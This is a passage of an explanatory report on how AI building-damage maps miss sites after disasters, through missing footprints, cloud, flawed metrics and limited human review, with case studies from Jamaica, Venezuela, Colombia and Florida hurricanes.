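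The problem also occurs without AI. In *Taking Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Seriously in Machine Learning*, Soden, Wagenaar and colleagues (2019) point out that conventional disaster data also neglect areas with poor or missing records, and these areas are often short of money. The records used can also be old. According to *Block-level vulnerability assessment reveals disproportionate impacts of natural hazards*, the April 2021 version of Hazus, FEMA's standard software for estimating disaster losses, still drew on the 2010 census, though with changes based on a newer inventory of structures.

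### Buildings without an outline

Satellite images show shacks as well as shops, which seems to make systems that use them safer. Most of these systems lose this advantage when they attach their results to building footprints, which Robinson and colleagues acknowledge can be missing or misaligned with the new image.

The effect of a missing building outline depends on which of HASTE's two methods the analyst picks. The first produces a pixel map that shows rubble even where there is no outline, so an analyst can still find it. The second describes each outlined building by its visual features and scores it from a few examples that the analyst has labelled. It updates in seconds but cannot detect damage outside the outlines. An agency that receives only a table of building scores cannot see that damage either, even if the analyst used the first method. The developers could avoid this by sending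 the pixel map along with the table.

*Fairness and accountability of AI in disaster risk management* (Gevaert, Carman and colleagues, 2021) reports that humanitarian mapping in OpenStreetMap, the free map that volunteers edit, has gone mainly to areas of past disasters, areas with an active local mapping community and areas that interest development agencies. The map has little information on rural or unprioritised areas. If a disaster strikes an area that mappers had not prioritised, responders may start with almost no outlines.

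Machine learning can draw the missing outlines and is the only realistic way to cover whole countries quickly, but it can leave gaps too. OpenDRI's *When community mapping meets artificial intelligence* reports a demonstration by Chris Arderne that a model that maps fewer, larger buildings can score better on a measure that counts pixels than one that maps more, smaller ones. If a warehouse of 2,000 square metres stands beside 40 houses of 25 square metres each, a model that finds only the warehouse has mapped two thirds of the built area but only one of the 41 buildings. Informal settlements consist largely of small buildings, so they stand to lose most from such a measure. Calculating the share of buildings found, separately for small and large ones, would reveal these omissions.

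Filling a gap in the data can also hide it. UrbanFootprint's *Earthquake Loss Methodology* (2025) explains how the US data company estimates earthquake losses for each parcel of land. Where a parcel has no match in the national structure inventory, the company fills in the missing attributes with typical values from neighbouring parcels, taking land use into account. This is sensible for estimating a city's total losses, since errors on single parcels partly cancel out, but it is riskier for a rescue team. An old brick shop among newer steel-framed ones could be recorded as steel-framed and given a misleadingly low risk score, and the team could not tell that the building material was a guess unless the map marked it as one. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (2025), a review, calls for accountable oversight of quality when AI is used to fill gaps in rural data.

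After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, a British research project called ORCHID took part in trials that began by searching for settlements. Software scanned satellite images for places where there might be houses, volunteers rated the images it selected, and a second program checked whether the volunteers agreed. Certain sites then went to specialist response teams for a closer look. This method suits places with few building records. But because the software chose which images the volunteers saw, a village it failed to recognise could still drop out before anyone saw it.

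### When calls and posts stop

Emergency calls and social media posts can fill some of the gaps in a map, but only where people can send a message. Even there, studies of two American hurricanes show that message counts are a poor substitute for a damage map. *Mapping the data shadows of Hurricane Sandy* (Shelton, Poorthuis and colleagues, 2014) maps tweets about the 2012 storm in the New York region and across the country, and argues that coordinates alone are too simple a guide to what such messages mean. *Spatial biases in crowdsourced data* (Fan, Esparza and colleagues, 2020) examines Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, and concludes that social media attention concentrates on populous areas. A triage system that ranks districts by the number of posts would therefore be ranking them partly by population.

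Phone records have a similar bias. Gevaert and colleagues note that analysts use them to estimate how many people are in an area before and after a disaster, and that the estimates may leave out vulnerable people who have no phone. Power cuts and broken masts also mean that the worst-hit district may send the fewest messages. A program that treats few messages as little need would rank that district last.

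Silence can even be evidence of damage. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 districts are badly hit, and that 30% of the badly hit districts go silent, compared with 2% of the others. Then 30 of the silent districts are badly hit and 18 are not, so a silent district has a 63% chance of being badly hit, compared with 10% for all districts.

The inference works only where people would normally have called. Suppose 10% of 1,000 hamlets are badly hit, and the hamlets are so small that 90% of the intact ones and 60% of the badly hit ones send no message in the same period. Then 60 silent hamlets are badly hit and 810 are not, so a silent hamlet has about a 7% chance of being badly hit, slightly below the starting 10%. A region-wide blackout also weakens the evidence. If it silences 30% of all districts regardless of damage, a silent district is no more likely to be badly hit than any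 other.

A model like One Concern's, which works from ground shaking and building types, has the advantage that it can flag a district from which nobody has called. But callers can report a store that the model left out, so an emergency office learns more from using both than from replacing calls with the model.

### Comparing the list with another source

The most direct check is to compare the system's list of sites with a source that its developers did not use. An analyst can divide the area into cells and compute, for each one:

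coverage = buildings with a score ÷ buildings expected from the other source

If a population layer shows 1,500 people in a cell and households there average five people, the cell probably has about 300 homes. If the system has scored 40 buildings, coverage is roughly 13%. A low figure is a reason to check the satellite image, but it doesn't prove that buildings are missing, because the homes may be in apartment blocks. Microsoft's lab already overlays population data on its damage maps to estimate how many people a disaster has affected, so this check would need little new data.

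The second source has to draw on different data and cover the kinds of places the first one misses. If a population layer uses the same building outlines, both layers will be blank in the same places. A population layer would also not have revealed Seattle's missing store, since nobody lives there. Finding it would have required a list of businesses, building permits or property tax records.

Even good building lists can conflict. The Port Townsend Leader reports that Washington State could not include its schools database in an inventory of dangerous masonry buildings, because the database did not record how hundreds of older buildings were constructed. The state's information on Seattle's schools also conflicted with the school district's list. Seattle's inventory of unreinforced masonry, meaning brick or stone walls without steel to hold them together, is more reliable. According to BTAA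 Geoportal's *Unreinforced Masonry Buildings (URM)*, city staff checked it against photographs, permit records and visits to selected buildings. An emergency office could compare a list like that with the software's list in an afternoon, well before any earthquake, and ask about every building that appears on only one of them.

Local staff can do a smaller version of this check by listing from memory the places where many people gather, such as stores, schools, stadiums and markets, and looking each one up on the map. This is close to what the Seattle official did, and it needs no access to the company's methods.

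The people who use the map also need to know where coverage is poor. GFDRR observes that knowledge of the data's limits often gets lost when data scientists hand a model over to planners. A separate map layer, with poorly covered cells shaded in a colour that cannot be mistaken for "undamaged", is harder to lose than a caveat in a manual. HASTE's second method keeps a table row for each building footprint outside the image, so the table still shows that nobody has assessed that building. A building with no footprint has no row, so the layer also has to show coverage by area. Cloud cover leaves a different kind of gap, because the system has a record of the building and can mark it unknown.

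For calls and posts, the equivalent is an expected number for each district, based on ordinary days and on what neighbouring districts are sending. When a district sends far fewer than expected, someone can phone the fire station or a school there, and send a vehicle if nobody answers. After a regional blackout, responders will have too many silent districts to visit at once. Outage maps from the power and phone companies help them decide where to go first, as does a forecast of where the ground shook hardest.

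## Damage maps from Jamaica to Venezuela: marking what could not be assessed

HASTE, Microsoft's damage-mapping platform, marks buildings hidden by cloud as "unknown" instead of "undamaged". According to Robinson and colleagues, HASTE and the workflows that preceded it have supported 31 disaster responses since early 2023. The maps of Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 and of the Venezuelan coast after the June 2026 earthquakes show how the "unknown" status can help responders and how easily they can lose that information.

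### A new model for each scene

A damage model learns which patterns of pixels went with damage in its training pictures. Broken concrete on a hillside looks little like splintered timber on a flat street, and the satellite's angle and resolution change from one response to the next. Robinson and colleagues cite a comparison across 13 disasters in which Valentijn and colleagues confirmed that a model trained on past events loses accuracy on a new one. Juan Lavista Ferres, who directs the Microsoft lab, told Fortune (2025) after the Myanmar earthquake that places, disasters and satellite pictures vary too much for one model to work everywhere. The models that score highest on benchmarks also need a picture of the same place from before the disaster, which may be years old or missing.

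HASTE therefore trains a new model on labelled patches of each scene. Training starts from a network that has already learned general visual features from ordinary photographs, and unlabelled pixels are ignored. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation office, instead offers a tool that produces a first damage map without new training, with optional fine-tuning.

A model made this way is trained to recognise only the kinds of damage that the analyst labelled. If all the labelled examples are flattened houses, it isn't trained to recognise a house that has shifted off its foundations. Nobody can test the model before the disaster, so it needs to be checked on every scene.

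The platform's second method scores buildings from a few labelled examples. The lab tested it on xBD using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen damaged building scores higher than a randomly chosen intact one. Random scoring would give 0.5. With 1% of the labels, a few dozen buildings per disaster, the best versions reached 0.84, against 0.77 for a conventional network trained on the same share. The platform's default version, which is fast and needs little computing power, reached 0.70. An analyst in a hurry may well keep the default, which would rank the intact building above the damaged one in about 30% of pairs, instead of 16%.

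### What a mistaken mark would teach the model

Labelling damage precisely takes time, but an analyst can quickly outline a large district that looks untouched. HASTE's first method can use these outlines as an optional second source of training. It adjusts the model to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = (1/|S|) Σ CE(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + (1/|C|) Σ pᵢ(damaged)

The first sum runs over S, the precisely labelled pixels. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. The second sum runs over C, the pixels in areas that the analyst marked as undamaged, and pᵢ(damaged) is the predicted probability of damage at pixel i. This term penalises predicting damage there, which should reduce false alarms.

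Suppose the analyst overlooks a collapsed house and mistakenly includes it in the marked areas, where it accounts for 200 of the 100,000 pixels. If the model lowers its probability of damage for the house from 90% to 10%, the second term of the formula falls by 0.8 × 200 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0016. Training therefore pushes the model towards missing the house.

The precise labels can counteract the penalty. If S contains 20,000 pixels and 200 of them show similar rubble with the correct label, the same change in those pixels would raise the first term by 2.2 × 200 ÷ 20,000, or 0.022. That is about 14 times the gain, so the model will probably still recognise such rubble. But if the house has sunk onto its ground floor with the roof in one piece, and no precise label shows anything like it, nothing counteracts the penalty. Because one model covers the whole scene, it could learn to miss such buildings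 in every district, including districts that nobody marked.

Checking the results may not expose the error, because an analyst who mistook the house for intact when outlining the district could easily do so again when looking at the same picture. A second analyst, preferably with a picture taken from another angle, would be more likely to notice the mistake.

### Cloud over Black River

Hurricane Melissa made landfall in Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025) dataset has a catalogue issue date of 31 October. The lab assessed four areas covering about 2,300 square kilometres, using satellite images for Black River and Montego Bay and aerial images for the parishes of St. Elizabeth and Westmoreland. Its models had an extra class for cloud, and the lab marked cloud-covered footprints as unknown in the published data.

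| | Footprints | Hidden by cloud | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black River (satellite) | 110,000 | 65,000 | 96% | 82% |
| Montego Bay (satellite) | 61,000 | 17,000 | 86% | 71% |
| St. Elizabeth (aerial) | not given | not given | 76% | 91% |

Black River's 96% sensitivity covers only the 45,000 building footprints that the satellite could see. If the buildings hidden by cloud were damaged at the same rate, the map flagged about 39% of all the damaged buildings in the scene. The same calculation gives 62% for Montego Bay, although that map had lower sensitivity. A manager comparing the two areas would need the cloud figures to see that the Black River map found a smaller share of the damage.

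St. Elizabeth had the highest precision of the three and the lowest sensitivity, at 76%. Cloud doesn't explain the low sensitivity, because the lab measured it on buildings it could assess. The lab estimated that 20,000 buildings in the parish were damaged, so at that sensitivity the map would have missed roughly 4,800 of them, with no "unknown" mark to prompt another look.

### From a sample to a damage total

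To get these percentages, an analyst draws a sample of buildings and labels each one by looking at the picture, and HASTE compares the labels with its predictions. The sample also gives an estimate of the total number of damaged buildings. The number of flags is a poor estimate of that total because false alarms raise it and misses lower it.

In the simplest version, an analyst checks n buildings chosen at random from N and finds that a share p of them are damaged:

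estimated total = N × p

95% confidence interval = N × (p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)])

The last fraction is the finite-population correction, which HASTE also applies. It narrows the interval when the sample is a large share of the buildings, and reduces its width to zero if the analyst checks every building.

Suppose there are 50,000 buildings and the analyst finds 62 damaged ones in a sample of 100. The estimate is 31,000, with an interval from about 26,000 to 36,000. The lab's estimate for Black River was nearly the same, at 31,000 damaged buildings, or 62%, with an interval from 26,000 to 37,000. If the lab used a simple random sample, an interval that wide implies a sample of about 75 buildings. The 96% sensitivity would then be based on fewer than 50 damaged buildings, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The estimate for Montego Bay was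 18,000 damaged buildings, or 49%, with an interval from 15,000 to 20,000.

The totals depend on choices that the intervals don't reflect. If 31,000 is 62% of the buildings, there must be about 50,000 in all, more than the 45,000 that were free of cloud. The Black River estimate therefore seems to include buildings hidden by cloud, on the assumption that they resemble the visible ones. That is reasonable for deciding how many tarpaulins to ship to the area, but a team can't use it to choose which hidden house to visit. The satellite estimates also leave out buildings of 50 square metres or less, including many small homes whose residents may need help as much as anyone.

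The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in reading the images. If damage isn't visible from above, the analyst will label the building intact, and a larger sample will only narrow the interval around a total that is too low.

### Checking against the picture and against the ground

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They call the Jamaican samples independent, but analysts label such samples from the imagery. Where there are no field data, the published sensitivity and precision therefore measure agreement with an expert's reading of the images.

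The lab's response to the Rolling Fork tornado of 24 March 2023 included both kinds of check. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab labelled 153 patches of a clear satellite picture from 25 March, trained a model and, on 26 March, gave the American Red Cross scores for 1,347 buildings.

For the first check, the team judged the damage to 250 randomly chosen buildings from the picture. Over the following weeks, Red Cross workers assessed 909 of the town's addresses in person. For the second check, the team used the 830 addresses it could match to a building footprint within 20 metres and left out the other 79.

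| Labels | Buildings | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the satellite picture | 250 | 96% | 74% |
| Ground inspection, "major damage" or "destroyed" | 830 | 86% | 80% |
| Ground inspection, "destroyed" only | 830 | 84% | 90% |

Surprisingly, the map's sensitivity was higher against the field data than against the picture, so checking a map against the picture doesn't always give a higher figure. Different definitions of damage may explain part of the gap. The field comparison counted only serious damage, while someone reading the picture may also have marked buildings with lighter damage, which the model missed. The two comparisons also used different sets of buildings.

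The last two rows show a more serious weakness. Together they imply that the workflow flagged 90% of the destroyed buildings but only about 15% of those with major damage, the next level down. The overall figure reached 80% because nearly nine in ten of the seriously damaged buildings in the comparison were destroyed. After a disaster that causes major damage to more buildings than it destroys, the same workflow could miss most of the buildings with major damage.

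Lowering the threshold would not have caught the missed buildings. The team already counted a building as flagged if the model classified any part of its footprint as damaged, so these buildings had scores of zero.

Reading the satellite image is still worthwhile because an analyst can do it within hours and catch gross errors, such as a model mistaking blue roofs for tarpaulins. The Red Cross results took weeks to collect, too late to correct the first map. The reliability of an analyst's reading depends on the disaster. Tornadoes and hurricanes tear off roofs, and satellite images can show that damage. But in the Turkish earthquake zone, the Copernicus analysts missed about half of the buildings that the ministry listed as collapsed, and the lab's own map showed 43% of the damaged health facilities.

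### The Venezuelan maps in use

On 24 June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela about 40 seconds apart, according to UN-SPIDER's *Supporting the International Response*. Two days later, *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (Sanchez, 2026) reported on a Microsoft map of 29,000 buildings in the coastal town of Catia La Mar. Microsoft's wider analysis combined five satellite scenes and covered about 210 square kilometres of the La Guaira coast. Nueva Prensa's *Microsoft utiliza inteligencia artificial para evaluar daños en edificaciones* reports that the analysis included 72,162 buildings, of which the system flagged 8,410 and could not assess 3,004 because of cloud.

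Nueva Prensa puts the damaged share at 11.7%, while Robinson and colleagues put it at 12%. The lower figure is the number of flagged buildings divided by the total number of buildings, which in effect counts the cloud-covered ones as undamaged. The difference hardly matters here because cloud hid so few buildings. In Black River, the same calculation would lower the damage rate from 62% of visible buildings to 25% of all buildings in the scene.

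Where scenes overlapped, the lab matched the records for each building and kept any disagreement between them as an uncertainty attribute for later review. Buildings with conflicting records are good candidates for a second look, because a wall that has fallen outwards may show in a picture taken from one side but not in another. A building that appears in only one scene can't have conflicting records, so if users sort the table by uncertainty, it may look more certain than buildings with two pictures, even though the lab knows less about it.

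Microsoft published the results through the UN's Humanitarian Data Exchange, where, according to the Croatian news site tportal, governments and aid groups can download damage maps. Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), relaying a Microsoft report, adds that the UN's humanitarian coordination office distributed the analysis, and that Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used it to identify badly hit areas and prioritise aid. These accounts don't show whether streets that weren't flagged waited longer for help.

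Other agencies used AI damage assessments to calculate totals. UNDP (2026) combined such assessments with building heights and other data to estimate that the earthquakes left 1.2 million tonnes of debris around La Guaira. Errors on single buildings partly cancel out in a total like this.

Volunteers also checked AI results from up to three sources. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* reports that 600 people contributed in four days through MapSwipe, an app for reviewing satellite pictures. The team's *Validated damage areas* explains that several volunteers looked at each area where AI had detected damage and marked it "damaged" or "not sure". The damage was confirmed if a majority chose "damaged".

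This procedure can remove false alarms, but it can't find sites the AI missed, because volunteers see only the areas it has flagged. International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026) lists a resulting product called "AI generated, Human validated building damages", and a hurried user might assume that people had also checked the places left blank. The mapping team warns that several volunteers can all be wrong and that remote checks remain incomplete without field data.

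### Ground surveys that could test the maps

Field data exist for La Guaira. Orinoco Tribune's *Venezuela's Minister Garcés* (2026) reports that official inspectors had evaluated 6,907 buildings there by 22 July. They labelled 3,237 green (habitable), 1,785 yellow (restricted use) and 1,885 red. El Carabobeño's *Miyamoto International inspecciona cerca de 10.000 edificios en La Guaira* (2026) describes a further survey by an engineering firm. CiudadCCS's *Se han realizado 65 mil inspecciones en siete estados tras sismos* reports that inspections in La Guaira had reached about 20,000 by 24 September.

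More than half of the buildings inspected by July were labeled yellow or red, while the satellite map flagged 12% of the buildings visible in its images. This gap doesn't prove that the map missed most of the damage, because inspectors probably went first to buildings that people had reported, and a yellow label can mean cracked masonry that no satellite would show.

A fair test would match each inspected address to a footprint, as the Rolling Fork team did, and count the red buildings that the map did not flag. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Robinson and colleagues give sensitivity and precision for Jamaica but not for Venezuela, so the accuracy of the Venezuelan map is unknown even when measured against a reading of the images.

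Totals from other agencies can't fill the gap, because they cover different areas. RSOE EDIS relays a radar-based estimate by Oregon State University researchers of 58,870 damaged or destroyed buildings across the whole affected region. The 890 affected structures in EU Space's *Image of the day* are from a single view of part of Caraballeda.

### Someone has to resolve the unknowns

Marking a building as unknown achieves little if the agency then filters the table for damaged buildings and sends teams only to those, because the filter removes the unknown buildings along with the undamaged ones. The lab's Jamaican estimates give an idea of how many damaged buildings the teams would miss, assuming that cloud was as likely to cover damaged buildings as intact ones.

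| Share of buildings damaged | Flagged | Unknown | Screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | 82% | 62% | 9% |
| Montego Bay | 71% | 49% | 17% |

An unknown building in Black River was about seven times as likely to be damaged as one that the map screened out, so it belonged near the top of the list. On the Venezuelan coast, where the map flagged 12% of the visible buildings, an unknown building was probably much less urgent. A manager therefore needs to know the damage rate nearby as well as a building's status.

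The manager also needs a way to work through the list. Fifty teams each visiting 40 buildings a day would need more than a month to cover the 65,000 hidden footprints in Black River. New pictures could shorten the list considerably. Black River is the capital of St. Elizabeth, so the aerial pictures of the parish may have shown some buildings that cloud hid from the satellite. A named person should have a deadline for ordering the pictures, running the comparison and deciding who will visit or phone the places that remain unknown. Otherwise, those places can go unchecked until the response ends.

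Using a later image has its own risk. After Cyclone Gezani, the lab mapped Toamasina, Madagascar, in February 2026 and parts of the city again in March. Many buildings that the first map classified as damaged appeared undamaged on the second. Robinson and colleagues list repair, cleanup, changed visibility and disagreement between the models as possible reasons.

The error rates alone could account for much of the change. The February map had a precision of 79%, so about 21 of every 100 flagged buildings were intact. The March map had a sensitivity of 83% and would have missed about 13 of the 79 damaged ones. If the two maps' errors were independent, about a third of the flagged buildings would have switched to undamaged even with no repairs. In RTVE's *La tecnología geoespacial y la IA analizan los edificios afectados* (2026), a Microsoft engineer says that repeated satellite analysis lets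 people follow Venezuela's recovery without constantly sending teams to take measurements. But a switch to undamaged is a weak reason to cancel a visit until someone has checked whether it reflects a repair or an error.

The earthquake that struck western Colombia on 10 August 2026 left the damage in whole districts unknown. According to Ya Libnan, Microsoft claims that HASTE maps informed decisions there within an hour of the quake. That is hard to reconcile with a process that needs a new satellite picture and then one to two hours of labelling and training, unless the lab used the faster second method on a picture that arrived almost immediately.

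The next day, the UN's coordinator in the country said that nobody knew exactly how badly the earthquake had hit rural and remote areas (Gokmen, 2026, *UN warns Colombia earthquake toll could rise as remote areas remain unassessed*). The authorities knew more about the major cities. By 13 August a government task force had processed 166 satellite pictures. *Colombia quake death toll rises to 273* (de Andres, 2026) also reports that Airbus had donated especially detailed pictures of the cities of Cali, Cartago, Manizales and Pereira. The epicentre, however, was near San José del Palmar, a small town in Chocó.

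## Drone imagery in US hurricanes: what human review of each result can correct

Drones can fly below the cloud that blocks a satellite's view. Each pixel of a drone picture usually covers 2 to 5 centimetres of ground, compared with 30 or more for a satellite, and after a US hurricane the teams typically start flying the next day. The volume of pictures then becomes the problem. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report that drone teams at recent disasters delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes a day, more than experts on the scene could examine. (The abbreviation sUAS stands for small uncrewed aerial systems, or drones.)

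Three researchers from Texas A&M University built a model that assesses building damage in drone images and used it in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in August and September 2024. They know of no earlier use of such a system on drone images in a real disaster response. The model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and the team inspected every result before passing any on to emergency managers. Because they also checked buildings that the model had labelled undamaged, they had a chance to find sites it had missed, unlike the volunteers in Venezuela, who looked only at areas that AI had flagged.

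### Two storms in rural Florida

The model gave low damage labels to most of the 222 buildings it assessed in Suwannee County after Debby, a Category 1 hurricane. It gave higher labels to the 193 buildings in Lafayette and Taylor counties after Helene, a Category 4. The model labels each pixel inside a building's outline and combines the pixels into one label for the building. It uses the four levels of the Joint Damage Scale plus a fifth class, "un-classified", for outlines with no building in them.

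The 18 minutes cover only the model's computation. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions* that the pictures took about a day to reach the researchers, because the connections from the field were slow and the drone teams had more urgent work. They also report that after one Helene flight, somebody carried the picture to the emergency managers by hand, and the model could not process it until the drone teams had gone home.

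The results were also hard to use at first. The researchers sent map files, but the emergency operations centre for Debby had only one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded. The researchers then added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which anyone could open. But a person who receives only addresses and labels can't tell when a label is wrong, so any correction has to happen before delivery.

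### A score that can reward missed sites

The researchers had tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data: two hurricanes, a tornado and a wildfire. It achieved a macro F1 of 0.554, while random labelling scored 0.175. The F1 score combines two measures for each damage class:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Suppose 40 buildings have major damage, and the model labels 50 buildings as having major damage, 20 of them correctly. For this class, precision is 40%, sensitivity is 50% and F1 is 0.44. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

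A score of 0.554 on unfamiliar disasters is far better than chance, but an agency can't tell from it how many damaged buildings the model labels undamaged. A model that makes this error more often can even score higher. Suppose a district has 800 undamaged buildings, 100 with minor damage and 100 with major damage. Two models each mislabel 50 of the buildings with major damage, one as "minor damage" and the other as "no damage", and label every other building correctly.

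| | Calls the 50 "minor damage" | Calls the 50 "no damage" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for "no damage" | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| F1 for "minor damage" | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 for "major damage" | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The second model screens out 50 seriously damaged buildings but gets the higher score, because 50 wrong labels affect a class of 800 much less than a class of 100. An agency choosing between the two would need to know each model's sensitivity for damage of any level, which is 100% for the first and 75% for the second.

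### A blurred picture and misplaced outlines

The reviewers' clearest success came at Dekle Beach, on Florida's Gulf coast, after Hurricane Helene. The drone team had reduced the image's resolution to send it over a weak connection. Each pixel covered about 25 centimetres, far coarser than in the model's training images. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution image, 82.6% of the labels changed. The total of 415 assessed buildings therefore includes some whose results did not reach any manager during the response.

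An error like this affects a whole batch, so a reviewer who knows what resolution the model needs can catch it without checking each house. Misplaced building outlines take more work to catch. If an outline lies partly over the lawn beside a collapsed house, the model assesses the lawn as part of the house.

The deployment paper reports that misalignment degraded the model's performance by at least 39.1%. That figure also comes from Dekle Beach, where the researchers moved 46 outlines into place by hand and reran the model. The labels changed for 18 of the 46 buildings, or 39.1%. This measures how unstable the labels were. It doesn't show how many were wrong, because nobody compared either set with the true condition of the houses. On the four test disasters, where the researchers could score the model against human labels, misaligned outlines lowered macro F1 from 0.554 to 0.524, a loss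 of about 5%. The outlines at Dekle Beach may have been further out of place than those in the test, but 39.1% is still probably a poor estimate of the accuracy an agency would lose.

A reviewer can spot a misplaced outline if the software draws it over the drone image. After Hurricane Debby, the researchers supplied one map with outlines drawn over the imagery and another with coloured outlines on a blank background. On the blank background, a shifted outline looks the same as a correct one. Moving outlines by hand delays the results, and Manzini and colleagues doubt that teams will do it in the field.

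Manzini told Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard University programme, that in the two hurricanes his team had found more problems with sensors and resolution than with socioeconomic factors (*How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*). But a few flights over rural neighbourhoods can't show how the model would treat a city's informal housing or apartment blocks.

### The cost of checking every building

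The researchers consider human oversight the only practical safeguard for now, but they write that their own team can't keep providing it because its members may not be available for the next disaster. Whether other people could take over depends on how long a check takes and how reliable it is.

If a careful check takes 30 seconds per building, the example town with 10,000 buildings would need 83 hours, or a little over one shift for each of ten people. The 72,162 buildings on Microsoft's Venezuelan map would need about 600 hours. That is a lot for a research group but not for an organised pool of volunteers, and 600 people helped check the Venezuelan results.

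An agency short of reviewers will be tempted to check only the flagged buildings. In the example town, this would cut the work from 83 hours to under nine, but reviewers would not catch the 400 buildings the AI missed. Sensitivity would be at most 60%, and lower if reviewers also rejected some correct flags.

*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what human review achieves. It analysed 74,128 labels that people gave to buildings in drone, aircraft and satellite pictures. Nearly all the annotators were school students, who started after a seven-minute lesson and some supervised practice. A reviewer approved, corrected or rejected their labels, and a committee later checked them all again.

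| Picture taken from | Labels the committee changed after the single review |
|---|---|
| Drone | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 20.86% |

The committee agreed with 83% of the changes reviewers made to students' labels for aircraft pictures and 77% for satellite pictures. Most of the committee's own changes were to labels that reviewers had left alone. Because of automation bias, someone checking a model's output may be even more likely to leave a label unchanged.

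On satellite pictures, 74% of the single reviewers' changes in severity lowered the damage level, often from minor or major damage to none. Of the committee's later changes in severity, 63% raised the level. If an agency relied on one reviewer per building, that person could cause a correctly flagged building to be missed.

These figures are a limited guide to checking AI results. The reviewers were correcting students, whose mistakes may differ from a model's, and the sources covered different disasters. No one verified the committee's labels on the ground, so a changed label shows disagreement, not necessarily an error. Manzini and colleagues recommend letting reviewers discuss cases as a group and concentrating review on low-resolution pictures. For triage, this would mean checking "no damage" labels from satellite pictures more closely than those from drone pictures.

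### From research team to local responders

According to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026), 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico had trained on the Texas A&M system, now called CLARKE, by late November. The university says the system is moving into operational use and that its users include responders in Florida. The number of trainees doesn't measure how often agencies have used the system in a disaster or how accurate it was.

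Manzini told the university that CLARKE delivers assessments in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours. In 2024, however, the pictures took about a day to arrive before CLARKE could assess them. The developers have since addressed this delay. Manzini and Gottron write in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that the system now runs offline on an ordinary laptop and produces predictions in under ten minutes. It also assesses roads and suggests routes, a feature that Florida's emergency managers particularly liked in exercises.

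Running the model in the field avoids sending pictures over a slow connection, but it also rules out remote reviewers, who would need those pictures. Someone on the drone team or in the local emergency office has to check the results instead. That person would probably have taken the developers' course, so what trainees learn about the model's errors now matters more.

The first formal course had 91 participants from 57 agencies. Instructors covered flight plans, file formats, the limits of aerial pictures and the direction in which the model tends to err. Participants asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model and were more interested in whether the output would fit their existing procedures. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said "maybe" and one said no.

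Manzini and colleagues conclude that researchers' measures of success don't match what practitioners care about, which is how fast and how well they can decide. That is a fair criticism of macro F1, which would not help anyone plan a day's visits. But an agency can't judge whether its decisions are good without knowing how many damaged buildings a model misses. Participants may have asked few questions because the instructors had already explained the errors, or because they expected the research team to keep checking the output. If they expected continued checking, the laptop version would leave them less protected than they think.

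### Half right within a day

Emergency managers may have good reason to care less about accuracy than researchers do. In tabletop exercises, where people talk through an imagined disaster, Florida practitioners told Manzini's team that they could work with 50% accuracy if the information arrived within a day. "Practitioners really tolerate errors well," Manzini told Data-Smart City Solutions. He concludes that current models are already good enough to use alongside human judgement.

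Responders have to send teams somewhere on the first day, with or without a map. Suppose a team must choose between two villages, only one of which is badly hit. Going to the wrong one first would delay help by 12 hours, and waiting for a full survey would delay it by 24. If a rough map identifies the right village 80% of the time, the average delay from following it is 2.4 hours (20% of 12). Choosing at random would mean an average delay of six hours, so even a map no better than chance would be better than waiting. Following the rough map saves an average of 21.6 hours compared with waiting, of which 18 come from leaving at once and 3.6 from the map itself.

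This arithmetic holds only if the team also visits the second village. If the team skips that village because the map shows "no damage", then in one case out of five it never visits the badly hit village.

The 50% figure also doesn't show what kinds of errors make up the other half. For example, if half of 200 buildings were damaged to various degrees, three models could each label 100 buildings correctly and still make different kinds of errors.

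| The model's errors | Damaged buildings flagged | Undamaged buildings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| It gives every damaged building the wrong damage level | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| It labels every undamaged building as damaged | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| It labels every damaged building as undamaged | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

All three are 50% accurate. The first would be excellent for deciding where to send inspectors, but not for ordering building materials. The second gives no guidance, but does no harm if the agency planned to visit everyone anyway. With the third, inspectors would not go to any of the damaged buildings. Real models make a mixture of these errors, and a manager who agrees to 50% accuracy has not specified which mixture is acceptable.

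The harm from an error also depends on how the manager uses the map. A manager who sends the first supply truck to the wrong place, or has a drone film the wrong streets, can correct that the next day, but ending a search, refusing an aid application or demolishing a house is hard or impossible to undo. The Florida practitioners' tolerance makes sense for a first-day map, but it doesn't justify using the same map a week later to close a case.

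### The same buildings from a drone and a satellite

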